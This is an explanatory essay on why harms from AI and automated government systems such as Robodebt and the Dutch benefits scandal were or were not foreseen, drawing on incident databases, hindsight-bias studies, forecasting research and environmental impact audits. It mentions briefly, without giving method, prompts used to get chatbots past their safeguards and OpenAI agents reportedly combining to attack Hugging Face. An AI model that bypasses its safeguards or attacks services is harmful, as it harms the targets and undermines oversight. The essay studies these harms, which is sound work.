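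*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee's report from December 2020, concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax authority, but also parliament for passing a law that made no allowance for hardship, ministers for pressing for toughness on fraud, and the administrative courts for upholding the all-or-nothing rule for years. The cabinet resigned the following month. A longer parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), found in February 2024 that government, parliament and the courts had all failed to protect people, and warned that it could happen again.

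### Excuses and useful ignorance

Parvin and Pollock show how people can use the phrase "unintended consequences" to end a conversation. In a scene they composed from their own experience, an enthusiast for smart cities praises a system that clears the road for ambulances. A colleague brings up mass surveillance, hacking and the long wait patients will still face at the hospital. He replies that there are always unintended consequences, and that hospitals have a separate budget. She has just named these consequences, so he is using the phrase to mean that they are somebody else's job, and can hardly mean that nobody could foresee them.

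Parvin and Pollock call this the "angel trick" because the designer, like an angel who only carries out God's orders, claims to control a small domain and to be powerless outside it. They also note that designers readily take credit when an unplanned effect turns out well. Their evidence is a composite scene, so it can't show how common this is, and designers do lack control over much of what happens around their products. But the Australian departments behaved similarly. DHS developed the scheme without properly involving its own lawyers, and Wilson did not check whether DHS had kept its promise to DSS to avoid averaging.

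People can also avoid responsibility by not finding out. The sociologist Linsey McGoey calls this strategic ignorance. In *The Logic of Strategic Ignorance* (2012) she argues that ignorance can help organisations deny liability after a crisis. In what she calls a knowledge alibi, people defend their own ignorance by pointing to that of a more senior expert. Australian ministers had an alibi of this kind after the Ombudsman's 2017 report, because the Ombudsman had looked at Robodebt and had not questioned its legality.

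In a small experiment, *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) observed people choosing not to learn how their decisions affected others. Participants could take either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. About three quarters chose the equal split. In another version, they saw only their own payment but could click to reveal the stranger's for free, and some 44 per cent did not. When the hidden payments were the same as in the first version, most participants took the $6.

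Strategic ignorance is harder to prove in an organisation, because an investigator has to show that somebody suspected a bad answer and avoided it. The NACC believed that officials in DHS's compliance branch had never understood the law. If so, they were ignorant, but not strategically. The Clayton Utz draft is not a case of either kind of ignorance, because DSS had asked the question and received the answer. By leaving the advice in draft, DSS could carry on as if the question were still open.

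### When foreseen harm can be justified

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman traced two centuries of arguments that reforms would backfire, from the French Revolution to the welfare state. He accepted that some reforms do, but doubted that it happens as often as opponents claim. He argued that governments usually make policy in small, repeated steps, so they have a good chance of noticing a perverse effect and correcting it. He also criticized reformers who see danger only in doing nothing, and wanted both sides to weigh the risks of acting against those of not acting.

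This is a reasonable warning for critics of AI, since anyone can list possible harms until a useful medical system looks too dangerous to try. It is less useful as a defence of Robodebt. DSS's lawyers were only explaining how the law required officials to count income, not opposing the recovery of overpayments. The public noticed the errors within months of the full launch, as Hirschman would have expected, but the government took almost three more years to stop.

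Foreseen harm can also be a fair price for a larger benefit. A traditional test is the principle of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. It allows an action with a foreseen bad effect under four conditions:

1. The action is not wrong in itself.
2. The person intends only the good effect.
3. The bad effect is not the means of achieving the good one.
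4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

A hospital that makes its sepsis alert more sensitive knows that nurses will get more false alarms. The change can pass this test, because the false alarms do not help the hospital find patients with sepsis, and earlier treatment may well be worth the interruptions. Robodebt fails the test because raising debts that the law did not support was wrong in itself, and because false debts counted towards the savings that were the scheme's purpose. The government also could not judge whether the harm was proportionate, because it had not estimated how many debts would be false.

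Philosophers disagree about whether it matters morally that someone foresaw a harm without intending it. Either way, a trade-off is easier to defend if the people who made it wrote down the expected harm beforehand and said why they accepted it.

### Who knew, and what would prove it

"They did not foresee it" can describe four quite different situations, and each needs its own evidence.

| Situation | Document that would prove it | Example |
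|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew | A review from before the launch that looked for this harm by a sound method and missed it, with no earlier warning in the published literature | Probably the exact way in which OpenAI's agents combined to attack Hugging Face |
| Outsiders knew | A publication or letter from before the decision | The 1999 brief that gunshot alerts would add to police workloads |
| Insiders knew but were not heard | An internal memo or test report, and a decision paper that leaves it out | DSS's 2014 legal advice, missing from the proposal that went to the cabinet committee |
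| Decision-makers knew | A briefing that describes the harm, with a signature, reply or minute from the person who decided | The internal account of Zuckerberg's response to Facebook's researchers |

It is almost impossible to prove that nobody knew, because one overlooked letter would refute it. The other situations are easier to establish, but the answer depends on whose decision is in question. Palmen's memo is evidence of what the managers who received it knew, but proving that a minister knew would take another document. OpenAI's testers also had doubts, but it is unclear how much of what they had noticed reached the people who approved the release.

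The answer can also change over time. Morrison's signature shows that DHS had told him by 20 February 2015 that the scheme would need legislation. It is weaker evidence of what he believed on 25 March, when the final proposal stated that the scheme would not need legislation, and the NACC accepted that he had relied on that proposal. The government had a direct warning from outside from December 2016, when the Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister then responsible. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, told ANU Reporter in *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he had also warned about averaging in 2017 and had thought, "they can't possibly have done that".

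Two recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would make such documents harder to lose. One is that officials attach any legal advice about the need for legislation to the budget proposal that ministers receive. The other is that departments finalise draft advice within three months or record why they have not. According to the NACC, by February 2026 the government had implemented the first recommendation and most of the group that includes the second.

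Rules like these may also encourage officials to put less in writing, and a missing document does not show that nobody knew. The NACC found no record of who had removed the 2014 advice from DSS's first reply to the Ombudsman, and none of the officials involved could remember. It reached its finding partly because Wilson, under questioning, accepted that she had probably removed it.

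## Which mechanisms account for most documented harm

Researchers have to count across hundreds of cases to find out which causes are common. Few of those cases are as well documented as Robodebt, and for most the only record is a handful of news articles. Public incident databases collect these articles to catalogue reported harms and near misses involving AI. A widely used one, the AI Incident Database, opened in November 2020 and held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025.

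### Six ways that AI does harm

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) sorts incidents from this database by how the harm came about. Hoffmann, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), derived six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already studied. Because those incidents were not chosen at random, she then classified a random sample of 200 to see whether the mechanisms still fit.

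| Mechanism | Intentional? | One of Hoffmann's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Yes | Apps that make fake nude pictures of real people |
| Misuse | Yes, by the user | Forum users who made celebrities' voices say hateful things |
| Attack on an AI system | Yes, by the attacker | Prompts that get a chatbot past its safeguards |
| AI failure | No | Arkansas software that miscalculated home care for more than 19% of the people in a programme |
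| Failure of human oversight | No | Software that flagged 97% of recordings of an English test as suspicious, after which staff ruled more than half of the tests invalid |
| Integration harm | No | Starbucks scheduling software that left staff with unpredictable hours |

AI failure contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents, or 44.5 per cent. A random sample of this size has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the share in the whole database was probably between 38 and 51 per cent. In 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether somebody had built a system to do harm or misused an ordinary one. Most incidents came from unintentional mechanisms, though an incident could have several mechanisms.

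Hoffmann's count of unintentional harms can't show how many were unforeseen. She regards intent as a spectrum that includes negligence and reckless disregard of harm that was easy to foresee. Outsiders seldom see the internal papers that would settle a borderline case, so she counted such cases as unintentional unless there was evidence to the contrary. Before the Royal Commission obtained the departments' files, a coder following this rule would have had no grounds for distinguishing Robodebt from an honest mistake.

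Hoffmann also warns that the database probably under-represents integration harm, because it depends on journalists, and a slower police response is less newsworthy than a deepfake. The study does not measure whether a second person would have sorted the incidents the same way.

The large share of failures supports the argument in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji and colleagues, 2022) that debates about AI policy tend to assume the systems work, when many do not. Raji and colleagues built a taxonomy of failures, including attempts at impossible tasks, from 283 reported incidents, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025).

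### Other counts of the same kind of data

Other researchers have categorized incidents and reached quite different totals. Li and colleagues covered only generative AI. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers incidents involving children, *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) covers privacy and ethics, and *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) covers incidents at work. The AI Incident Tracker, described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, is the broadest effort and uses a language model to classify incidents in the AI Incident Database.

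In this table, α and κ measure how much coders agree beyond chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Coding | Incidents | Categories | Result | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | 1,600 | Intent, and timing before or after deployment | About half intentional, 2% before deployment | Model reportedly agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other |
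| Li and colleagues | 499 | 14 failure modes in four stages, several allowed per incident | Use 301, development 118, design 112, release 9 | Two coders discussed each disagreement until they agreed |
| Jiao and colleagues | 1,331 | One main failure per incident | Deployment and governance 779, misuse 297, model 196, privacy 59 | α = 0.67 for failures, on 150 incidents |
| *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* | 202 | Human, technical, developer, organisational and governmental causes, several allowed | Human 34%, technical 12%, developer 5% | Two coders resolved disagreements in meetings |
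| De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues | 214 | 12 pairs of opposite traits, such as practical or imaginative | 83% put down to traits that workers did not want | κ = 0.79, but only on whether an incident happened at work |

The reliability of these codings is modest or uncertain. Jiao and colleagues call their results on failures provisional, because an α below 0.80 supports only tentative conclusions. The MIT tracker's home page says that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation, though its overview page promises an article on how well its model agrees with experts. Mylius, who developed the tool, estimated from spot-checks in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) that a person would have rated the harm's severity one or two points differently in about a fifth of incidents.

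MIT's finding that half of incidents are intentional seems to conflict with Hoffmann's finding that most are unintentional, perhaps partly because the contents of the database have changed. In an earlier CSET coding, which the AI Incident Database publishes as *CSETv0*, two annotators classified each incident, and the totals were 72 accidents, 24 unclear cases and only 4 deliberate or expected harms. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the intentional share then rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to insufficiently capable or robust systems fell. Tools that generate pictures, voices or video now account for around half of all reported incidents, and many of those incidents are scams.

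The total also depends on whose intention counts. A scammer who clones a voice intends harm, but the company that sold the voice software may not have foreseen the scam.

MIT's split by stage places only 2 per cent of incidents before deployment because people mostly get hurt once a system is in use, even when the fault is much older, as with the care-management software whose maker trained it to predict cost. The figure therefore does not measure how often developers make mistakes before launch. Li and colleagues, who coded what had gone wrong, assigned 230 failures to design and development.

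Their list also has a category called "unanticipated use", for cases where a developer had not foreseen a plausible use of its product. They applied it to only 6 of 499 incidents. The figure is probably low because the coders relied on news reports, which describe what a system did to someone but seldom what its developers had imagined beforehand.

Model failures make up 15 per cent of the incidents involving children but 44.5 per cent of Hoffmann's sample, and much of that gap may come from differing definitions. When Snap's chatbot discussed unsuitable subjects with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, Jiao and colleagues recorded a breach of the norms of its setting, but another coder could reasonably call it a model failure. They recorded a model failure when a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun and armed police handcuffed a pupil. They noted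 that the harm was severe because nobody had to confirm the alert before the police came. The totals omit that missing step because each incident is assigned only one main failure.

The 83 per cent figure for workplace incidents is the clearest example of how the choice of categories affects the result. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues had a language model judge whether an AI system had shown a trait that workers did not want, and whether the incident would still have happened without it. Under this method, a legal tool that invents court cases is classed as too imaginative. The list has twelve pairs of traits, so most incidents will fit at least one, and a different list would have produced a different leading cause.

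### Why the categories do not match Merton's

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes taxonomies that classify incidents by cause from those that classify them by harm. Even those that classify by cause mostly record where something went wrong and who, if anyone, intended it. Merton's causes concern what the people responsible knew, believed and wanted. The Arkansas software could have failed because nobody had the data to test it (ignorance), because the agency wrongly trusted it (error), or because somebody wanted it running by a certain date (immediate interest). All three would fall into Hoffmann's category of AI failure.

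Some mechanisms can still be classed as error or ignorance. Deploying a system for a task it can't do is usually error, because a trial on past cases would normally have exposed the problem. Failures so rare that they appear only among millions of users are closer to ignorance. Failures of human oversight are usually error too. The belief that staff will catch a machine's mistakes has been doubtful at least since Bainbridge wrote about power stations in 1983, and the 97 per cent rate of suspected cheating in the English test should have been an obvious warning.

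Integration harm is harder to place on Merton's list. Starbucks' software served the company's interest in lower costs, and Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that the company meant to cause hardship. In Chicago, planners considered only part of the situation and also lacked figures for the delay. Misuse and attacks need a separate judgement about the developer, who made an error if the method was already well known and was probably ignorant of it if it was new. Harm by design falls outside the list because it was intended.

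None of the six mechanisms corresponds to basic values or self-fulfilling predictions. A model that helps cause what it predicts looks accurate, so someone classifying incidents has no failure to record.

On this mapping, error is probably the most common cause of the unintentional harms recorded in the database. This inference from Hoffmann's count assumes that a check was available in most of the 89 failures, which nobody has verified.

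### What distorts the counts

Journalists decide most of what enters the databases. Allmendinger and colleagues combined three of them and found that the companies providing or deploying the systems had reported fewer than 2 per cent of incidents. Faults that developers find and fix in testing are therefore largely missing, as are incidents too technical or dull for news coverage. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) acknowledges that sampling bias heavily affects the AI Incident Database's statistics, and instead compares incidents that drew a response with similar ones that did not.

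The databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, which excludes harms that develop gradually, such as a loss of skill or a chatbot user's withdrawal from friends. Jiao and colleagues found that sexualised images were the most common harm to individual children in their data, but they also warn that dependence on a chatbot develops in private and rarely produces an event to report.

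Entries also differ in how many people they cover. One concerns ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending, which analysed the scores of more than 18,000 people, while another may concern a single fake recording. A cause that ranks first by number of incidents may therefore rank much lower by amount of harm.

People disagree even on simple coding decisions. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports a test that had just a few people judge whether incidents matched a given topic. Their average κ was 0.56 for injuries involving autonomous vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots. Deciding why an engineer overlooked something is much harder than classifying an incident by topic.

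### Hindsight bias

Coders also know how each case ended. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of such knowledge. He gave students a short account of the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group was not told the outcome. Four other groups were each told that a different outcome was the true one. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

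Students who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34 per cent, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 per cent. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21 and 38 per cent, so a false ending had a similar effect to a true one. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still rated the one they had been given as more likely. He called this "creeping determinism", as Scientific American recounts in *The perils of hindsight judgment*.

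Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. The wider literature finds a fairly small effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely. They calculated that the bias might change the decisions of between 0 and 27 per cent of people, depending on the situation.

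*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which is close to the earlier estimate once both are on the same scale. If estimates follow a bell curve, someone who knows the outcome would give it a higher probability than someone who does not know it about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no bias.

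An effect of this size could tip borderline cases from ignorance to error, though it would not turn a real surprise into an obvious blunder. A harm counts as error if a reasonable check would have revealed it, and the right check is much easier to think of once the harm is known. Courts have the same difficulty. Roese and Vohs (2012) note that many countries' laws judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known at the time, yet experiments find that hindsight bias routinely affects such judgements. Counts that rely on coders' judgement will therefore tend to overstate error and understate ignorance.

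### The cases compared

The cases in the following table are illustrations, not a representative sample. Inquiries, journalists or researchers documented them unusually well, and several are included because they are good examples of a particular cause. Where officials had been warned, as with Robodebt and England's exam grades, the cause listed is a reason they went ahead.

| Case | Main cause | Second cause | Who foresaw the harm | Evidence |
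|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunshot sensors in Chicago | Error | Ignorance | Researchers, in general terms | 1999 brief warning of extra police work |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | Ignorance | Immediate interest | OpenAI, in general terms | Its 2024 safety document |
| Care-management software | Error | Immediate interest | Health researchers, in general terms | Earlier studies of unequal spending on Black patients |
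| Tay | Error | Ignorance | Nobody identified | Microsoft's later admission of an oversight |
| First Epic sepsis model | Error | None shown | Nobody identified | Michigan's test, which shows only that a check was possible |
| DOGE's contract program | Error | Immediate interest | Nobody identified | The 10,000-character limit in the code |
| GPT-4o update | Immediate interest | Error | Some of OpenAI's testers, vaguely | Postmortem and interviews with employees |
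| Facebook's 2018 ranking | Error | Basic values | Facebook's researchers, after launch | Leaked internal documents |
| Gemini's pictures of people | Error | Possibly basic values | Nobody identified | Google's own explanation |
| England's exam grades | Basic values | Immediate interest | Ofqual and outside experts | Tests on 2019 results, warnings in July 2020 |
| Possible loss of skill in colonoscopy | Ignorance | Error | A European medical society, in general terms | Its 2019 guidelines |
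| Bug reports sent to curl | Combined effect of separate choices | Immediate interest | Nobody identified | The project leader's later accounts |
| Robodebt | Immediate interest | Ignorance of the law | Government lawyers | Legal advice from 2014 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Immediate interest | Error | A tax authority lawyer, after the first families had lost benefits | Her memo of March 2017 |

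Error is the main cause in seven of the fourteen cases and the second cause in three more. Immediate interest is the main cause in three but appears in eight. These counts don't show how common each cause is among AI harms in general, since a different choice of cases would change them. Some of the classifications are also debatable. Someone who put more weight on Facebook's falling comment numbers could list immediate interest instead of basic values as a cause in that case, and hindsight bias may have caused a case or two of ignorance to be classified as error.

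The last two columns are more reliable because they are based mostly on documents with known dates. In seven cases somebody foresaw the harm before launch, though often only in general terms. "Nobody identified" means only that no warning is known.

None of the fourteen has a self-fulfilling prediction as its main cause, but that may be because such harms are hard to notice rather than rare.

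## How accurately people predict the effects of interventions

Somebody foresaw the harm in seven of those fourteen cases, but this does not show that people predict well, because nobody recorded the warnings that turned out to be wrong. A fair test needs forecasts that people wrote down before anyone knew the result, so that hindsight bias can't alter them, and it has to include the forecasts that were wrong. Researchers have collected many such forecasts, but hardly any are about AI deployments, so most of the evidence comes from gyms, dams and elections.

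### Forecasts of social experiments

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) had nearly 10,000 online workers alternate between two keys for ten minutes, earning a point for each pair of presses. Different groups had different incentives, such as payment per point, delayed payment or a comparison with other people's scores. More than 200 academic experts saw the results for three groups and forecast the results for the other 15.

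The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the results and beat 96 per cent of the individual forecasts. Averaging works when some forecasts are too high and others too low. If three experts forecast gains of 2, 5 and 11 per cent and the true gain is 7 per cent, they are wrong by 3.7 percentage points on average, but their average forecast of 6 per cent is wrong by only 1. Experts as a group also forecast the scores more accurately than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the treatments from best to worst, which is what someone choosing a treatment needs. Accuracy was not correlated with academic rank or citations.

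Averaging forecasts can't remove an error that all the forecasters share, such as optimism. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast predicted well which effects would be larger, but forecasters overestimated effects on average. Experts in the field were no more accurate than other forecasters, and people who were more confident were less accurate.

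Experts who overestimate the effects of interventions can forecast less accurately than someone who assumes there are none. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compared experts' forecasts with simple rules, one of which was that a nudge never has any effect. Suppose two nudges raise vaccination rates by 1 and 2 percentage points, and an expert forecasts 4 and 8. She has ranked the nudges correctly and has the ratio right, but her errors are three times as large as those of someone who forecast zero for both.

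*Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman et al., 2021) tested 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise on about 61,000 gym members, and impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would do best. Some 45 per cent of the programmes significantly increased weekly gym visits, by between 9 and 27 per cent, and 8 per cent had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended. The best one gave people a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout. Predicting the ranking was hard because each programme had only about 1,100 people on average and many of the effects were similar, so chance must have decided part of it.

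Grossmann and colleagues (2023) tested forecasts of social trends in the United States, such as life satisfaction, prejudice and political polarisation, rather than the effects of interventions. In two tournaments, with 86 and 120 teams, social scientists made monthly forecasts for up to a year. UCLA Anderson Review reports that they were on average no more accurate than members of the public or simple statistical methods, such as assuming that the historical average would continue. The first tournament began in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic had just made past trends a poor guide to the future. But predicting an intervention's results also involves predicting trends. A school that expects a new tutoring program to raise marks has to know how marks would have changed without it.

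### Audits of environmental impact statements

Environmental planning has the closest long record to compare with AI impact assessments. Since 1970, US law has required federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before a major project, predicting how it will affect its surroundings. Many other countries copied the idea. In principle, anyone can return to a dam or road some years after it is built and compare its actual effects with the predictions.

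Many predictions in environmental impact statements are too vague to check. In a sample of 29 American statements, mostly from the mid-1970s, fewer than a quarter of the 1,105 forecasts contained a number. One statement about a housing development in St Paul, Minnesota, said that the local schools had enough capacity for the extra pupils. Enrolment at the nearest school had halved, so it could have doubled without proving the forecast wrong. Auditors looked for evidence on 239 of the predicted impacts. They rated 65 forecasts as close to what happened, 64 as within the range of a vague forecast and only 15 as plainly inconsistent with the facts.

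Some of those 15 were badly wrong. A statement on a Virginia suburb next to a police firing range said that "there is no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range". In April 1983 a few dozen stray bullets hit houses and gardens there. Near Boston, engineers deepened a channel so that larger tankers could use it, but fewer large tankers came because the power station that had received most of them closed. The engineers had probably judged the channel correctly but had not allowed for a change in energy policy.

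In a 1991 audit of Australian environmental impact statements, Ralf Buckley found monitoring data good enough to test predictions for only a few per cent of them. Where he could compare a numerical forecast with the result, he scored it by the ratio between the two, so that 100 per cent was a perfect match. The average score was 44 per cent, so the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of roughly two. Forecasts were less accurate where the impact was worse than expected (33 per cent) than where it was milder (53 per cent).

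British results look better. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) took 865 predictions from 28 projects and could check 488 of them. It found 383 accurate or nearly accurate, which is almost four fifths of those checked but only 44 per cent of the total. In *Effective Impact Prediction*, Molefe judged 85 per cent of the predicted impacts of three large South African power projects to be accurate. She suspected that consultants list many impacts to lower the risk of leaving one out, since there is little consequence for them if several never occur.

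Predictions of benefits deserve more suspicion because they usually come from the company seeking permission. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts for three coal mines in endangered caribou habitat in British Columbia with the mines' later performance. The mines delivered 59 per cent of the promised jobs and 34 per cent of the promised tax revenue. An official who weighed the promised benefits against the harm to the caribou would have overestimated the case for the mine, even if the harm was predicted accurately.

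### What the forecasting tournaments found

The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the average expert on politics and economics hardly beat simple rules such as predicting "no change". From 2011 to 2015 he helped run the Good Judgment Project, which entered a forecasting tournament organised by an American intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a named leader losing office by a certain date.

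The organisers used the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Someone who gives 80 per cent to an event that happens scores 0.04, and someone who gives 50 per cent scores 0.25, so lower is better. Because the project assigned volunteers to different conditions at random, it could measure what helped:

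- **Training.** Less than an hour's instruction, for example on starting from how often similar events have happened, improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent (Chang and colleagues, 2016).
- **Teams.** People who shared information and argued with teammates beat people who worked alone. The project put the top 2 per cent, whom it called superforecasters, in teams together, and they improved further.
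- **Aggregation.** The best results came from averaging many forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records, and then moving the average further from 50 per cent. If five people each have different evidence and all say 70 per cent, the evidence taken together justifies more than 70.

These gains apply to questions with a clear answer and a near deadline, since most of the tournament's questions closed within a year. The experts in Tetlock's earlier work did little better than chance when forecasting about five years ahead. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* checked 40 breakthrough technologies that MIT's *Technology Review* had picked 10 to 15 years before, and found that four had passed $10 billion in sales. This is a strict test, since a technology can matter without selling that much. *Delphi method applicability in drug foresight* reviewed predictions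 that a panel of Finnish drug experts made around 2010. The panel predicted continuing trends, such as rising drug use, better than changes in which drugs were popular, and addiction care moved in the opposite direction from what they expected.

A forecast of a deployment's effect is also harder to score than a forecast of an event, such as whether a minister will resign by June. To score a forecast of how much longer callers will wait if sensors are installed, someone has to estimate how long they would have waited without the sensors, which nobody observes directly. Topper and Ferrazares built such a comparison for Chicago.

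### Forecasts of AI progress

Good forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of what share of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best model would solve by the middle of 2022. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent, but the best model solved 50 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran a longer tournament in 2022 and scored its near-term questions in 2025. Superforecasters put the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and AI specialists put it at 8.6 per cent. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists were also closer on several other tests of AI models, though they still underestimated progress.

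A few benchmarks that moved together are a small sample, and the forecasters could have overestimated progress if it had stalled. But underestimates like these matter for foreseeing harm, because a risk assessment depends on assumptions about what the system can do and how people will use it. OpenAI, for example, had anticipated emotional reliance on ChatGPT but not the scale of that reliance.

### Language models that predict experiments

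Language models can make forecasts much more cheaply. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants and 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans would, once with each version of the experiment's text, and used the difference between the simulated answers as the forecast.

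An earlier version of the paper, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 between the forecasts and the true effects, as good as human forecasters or better. Forecasts can correlate highly with the true effects and still get their sizes wrong. If three treatments raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model forecasts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is 1, but every forecast is four times the true effect.

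Hewitt and colleagues looked separately at studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, because the model could have reproduced published findings from that data rather than predicted them. Accuracy remained high for the unpublished studies.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, applied a stricter version of this test to newer models and to field as well as survey interventions. She gave the models researchers' written study plans, without internet access, and scored their forecasts against results that became public only after each model's cutoff. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. She also asked the models to report any results they recognised. They recognised none in the sample but some from papers she had excluded because of earlier disclosures, which suggests that the check can work.

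The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, or about 5 points on a school test with a standard deviation of 100 points. Guessing the average effect in the other papers would have given a median error of about 8 points. The average errors, which large misses affect more, were closer, at about 10 points for the model and 12 for the simple guess. The model was more accurate, but a planner who used it instead of the simple guess would often reduce the error by only a few points.

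The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked each model for ranges that should contain the result 80 per cent of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75 and 83 per cent of the time, and errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider. An organisation could therefore use a model to forecast twenty effects it expects, and reserve trials for those with the widest ranges. Vivalt cautions that well-documented studies may be the easiest to forecast.

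Effects on groups are harder to simulate. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated people discussing foreign-policy decisions, either as equals or as advisers to a leader. In five of six comparisons, the treatment moved the simulated groups in the same direction as the human groups, though the size of the simulated effect could be wrong. This is weaker evidence than Vivalt's because the human results had been public since 2022, so the models may have seen them in training.

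A prediction of the average effect may also miss harm to the people who fare worst. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), models can predict the results of field experiments in economics but are less reliable when gender, ethnicity or social norms are involved. A model might correctly predict that care management helps the average patient and still miss the racial bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found in how patients were selected for it.

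### Effects that nobody has listed

In nearly all of this research, forecasters were told which outcomes to predict. DellaVigna and Pope told their experts that the outcome was points. Vivalt asked about outcomes that researchers had said they would measure. Thinking of an effect that isn't on a list is a different task from estimating the size of one that is, so these forecasts are little evidence of how well people do it.

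If Chicago had asked ten police planners how much its gunshot sensors would delay other calls, their average answer would quite likely have been in the right direction and perhaps roughly the right size, but thinking to ask the question was harder than estimating the answer.

Methods that improve estimates can make it harder to identify unlisted harms. Averaging ten forecasts reduces the influence of any one person's unusual view, but at first only one person may think of an unlisted harm. If each of ten people independently has a 10 per cent chance of thinking of a particular harm, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them will (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A vote on the most likely harms would then probably drop it, because most of the group would not have thought of it. If all ten have the same training and job, the chance that anyone thinks of it may be little better than 10 per cent. Premortems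 and similar methods are meant to draw out unusual ideas before anyone ranks them.

Audits of environmental statements are the main evidence on omissions, and they seem to show that few impacts are missed entirely. The American auditors found three impacts that the statements had missed, two of them minor benefits, and another five that the statements had greatly understated. The British audit found six unpredicted impacts across 28 projects. In the South African projects Molefe studied, the reports missed 9 per cent of the impacts that occurred. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, a note from EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, also says that planners rarely miss an impact altogether but often get its size wrong.

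However, these counts are probably too low. Agencies seldom keep records of things they did not expect to change, and the American auditors had to rely on 120 interviews to find unexpected effects. The interviews would have missed any effect that no one had noticed. Planners of roads and dams also have decades of earlier projects to learn from and a statutory list of subjects to cover, while a company releasing a general chatbot in 2022 had neither.

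## Methods for imagining harms before deployment

No statute lists the effects a company must consider when it releases a chatbot, so the company has to draw up its own list. Several methods are supposed to help. Researchers have tested some of them, usually by counting the harms people name or asking how confident they feel, and very rarely by checking which harms later happened.

### Premortems

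In a premortem, a team assumes that its project has failed and lists the reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the exercise in 2007, and Collins sets out Klein's steps in *The premortem*. The leader describes the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone silently writes down reasons, including any they would normally be too polite to mention. Starting with the project manager, people read out one reason each until the lists run out, and the manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

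Silent writing helps when only one person has thought of a problem. In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for planning air campaigns. One member said nothing until the premortem, then pointed out that the software would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it.

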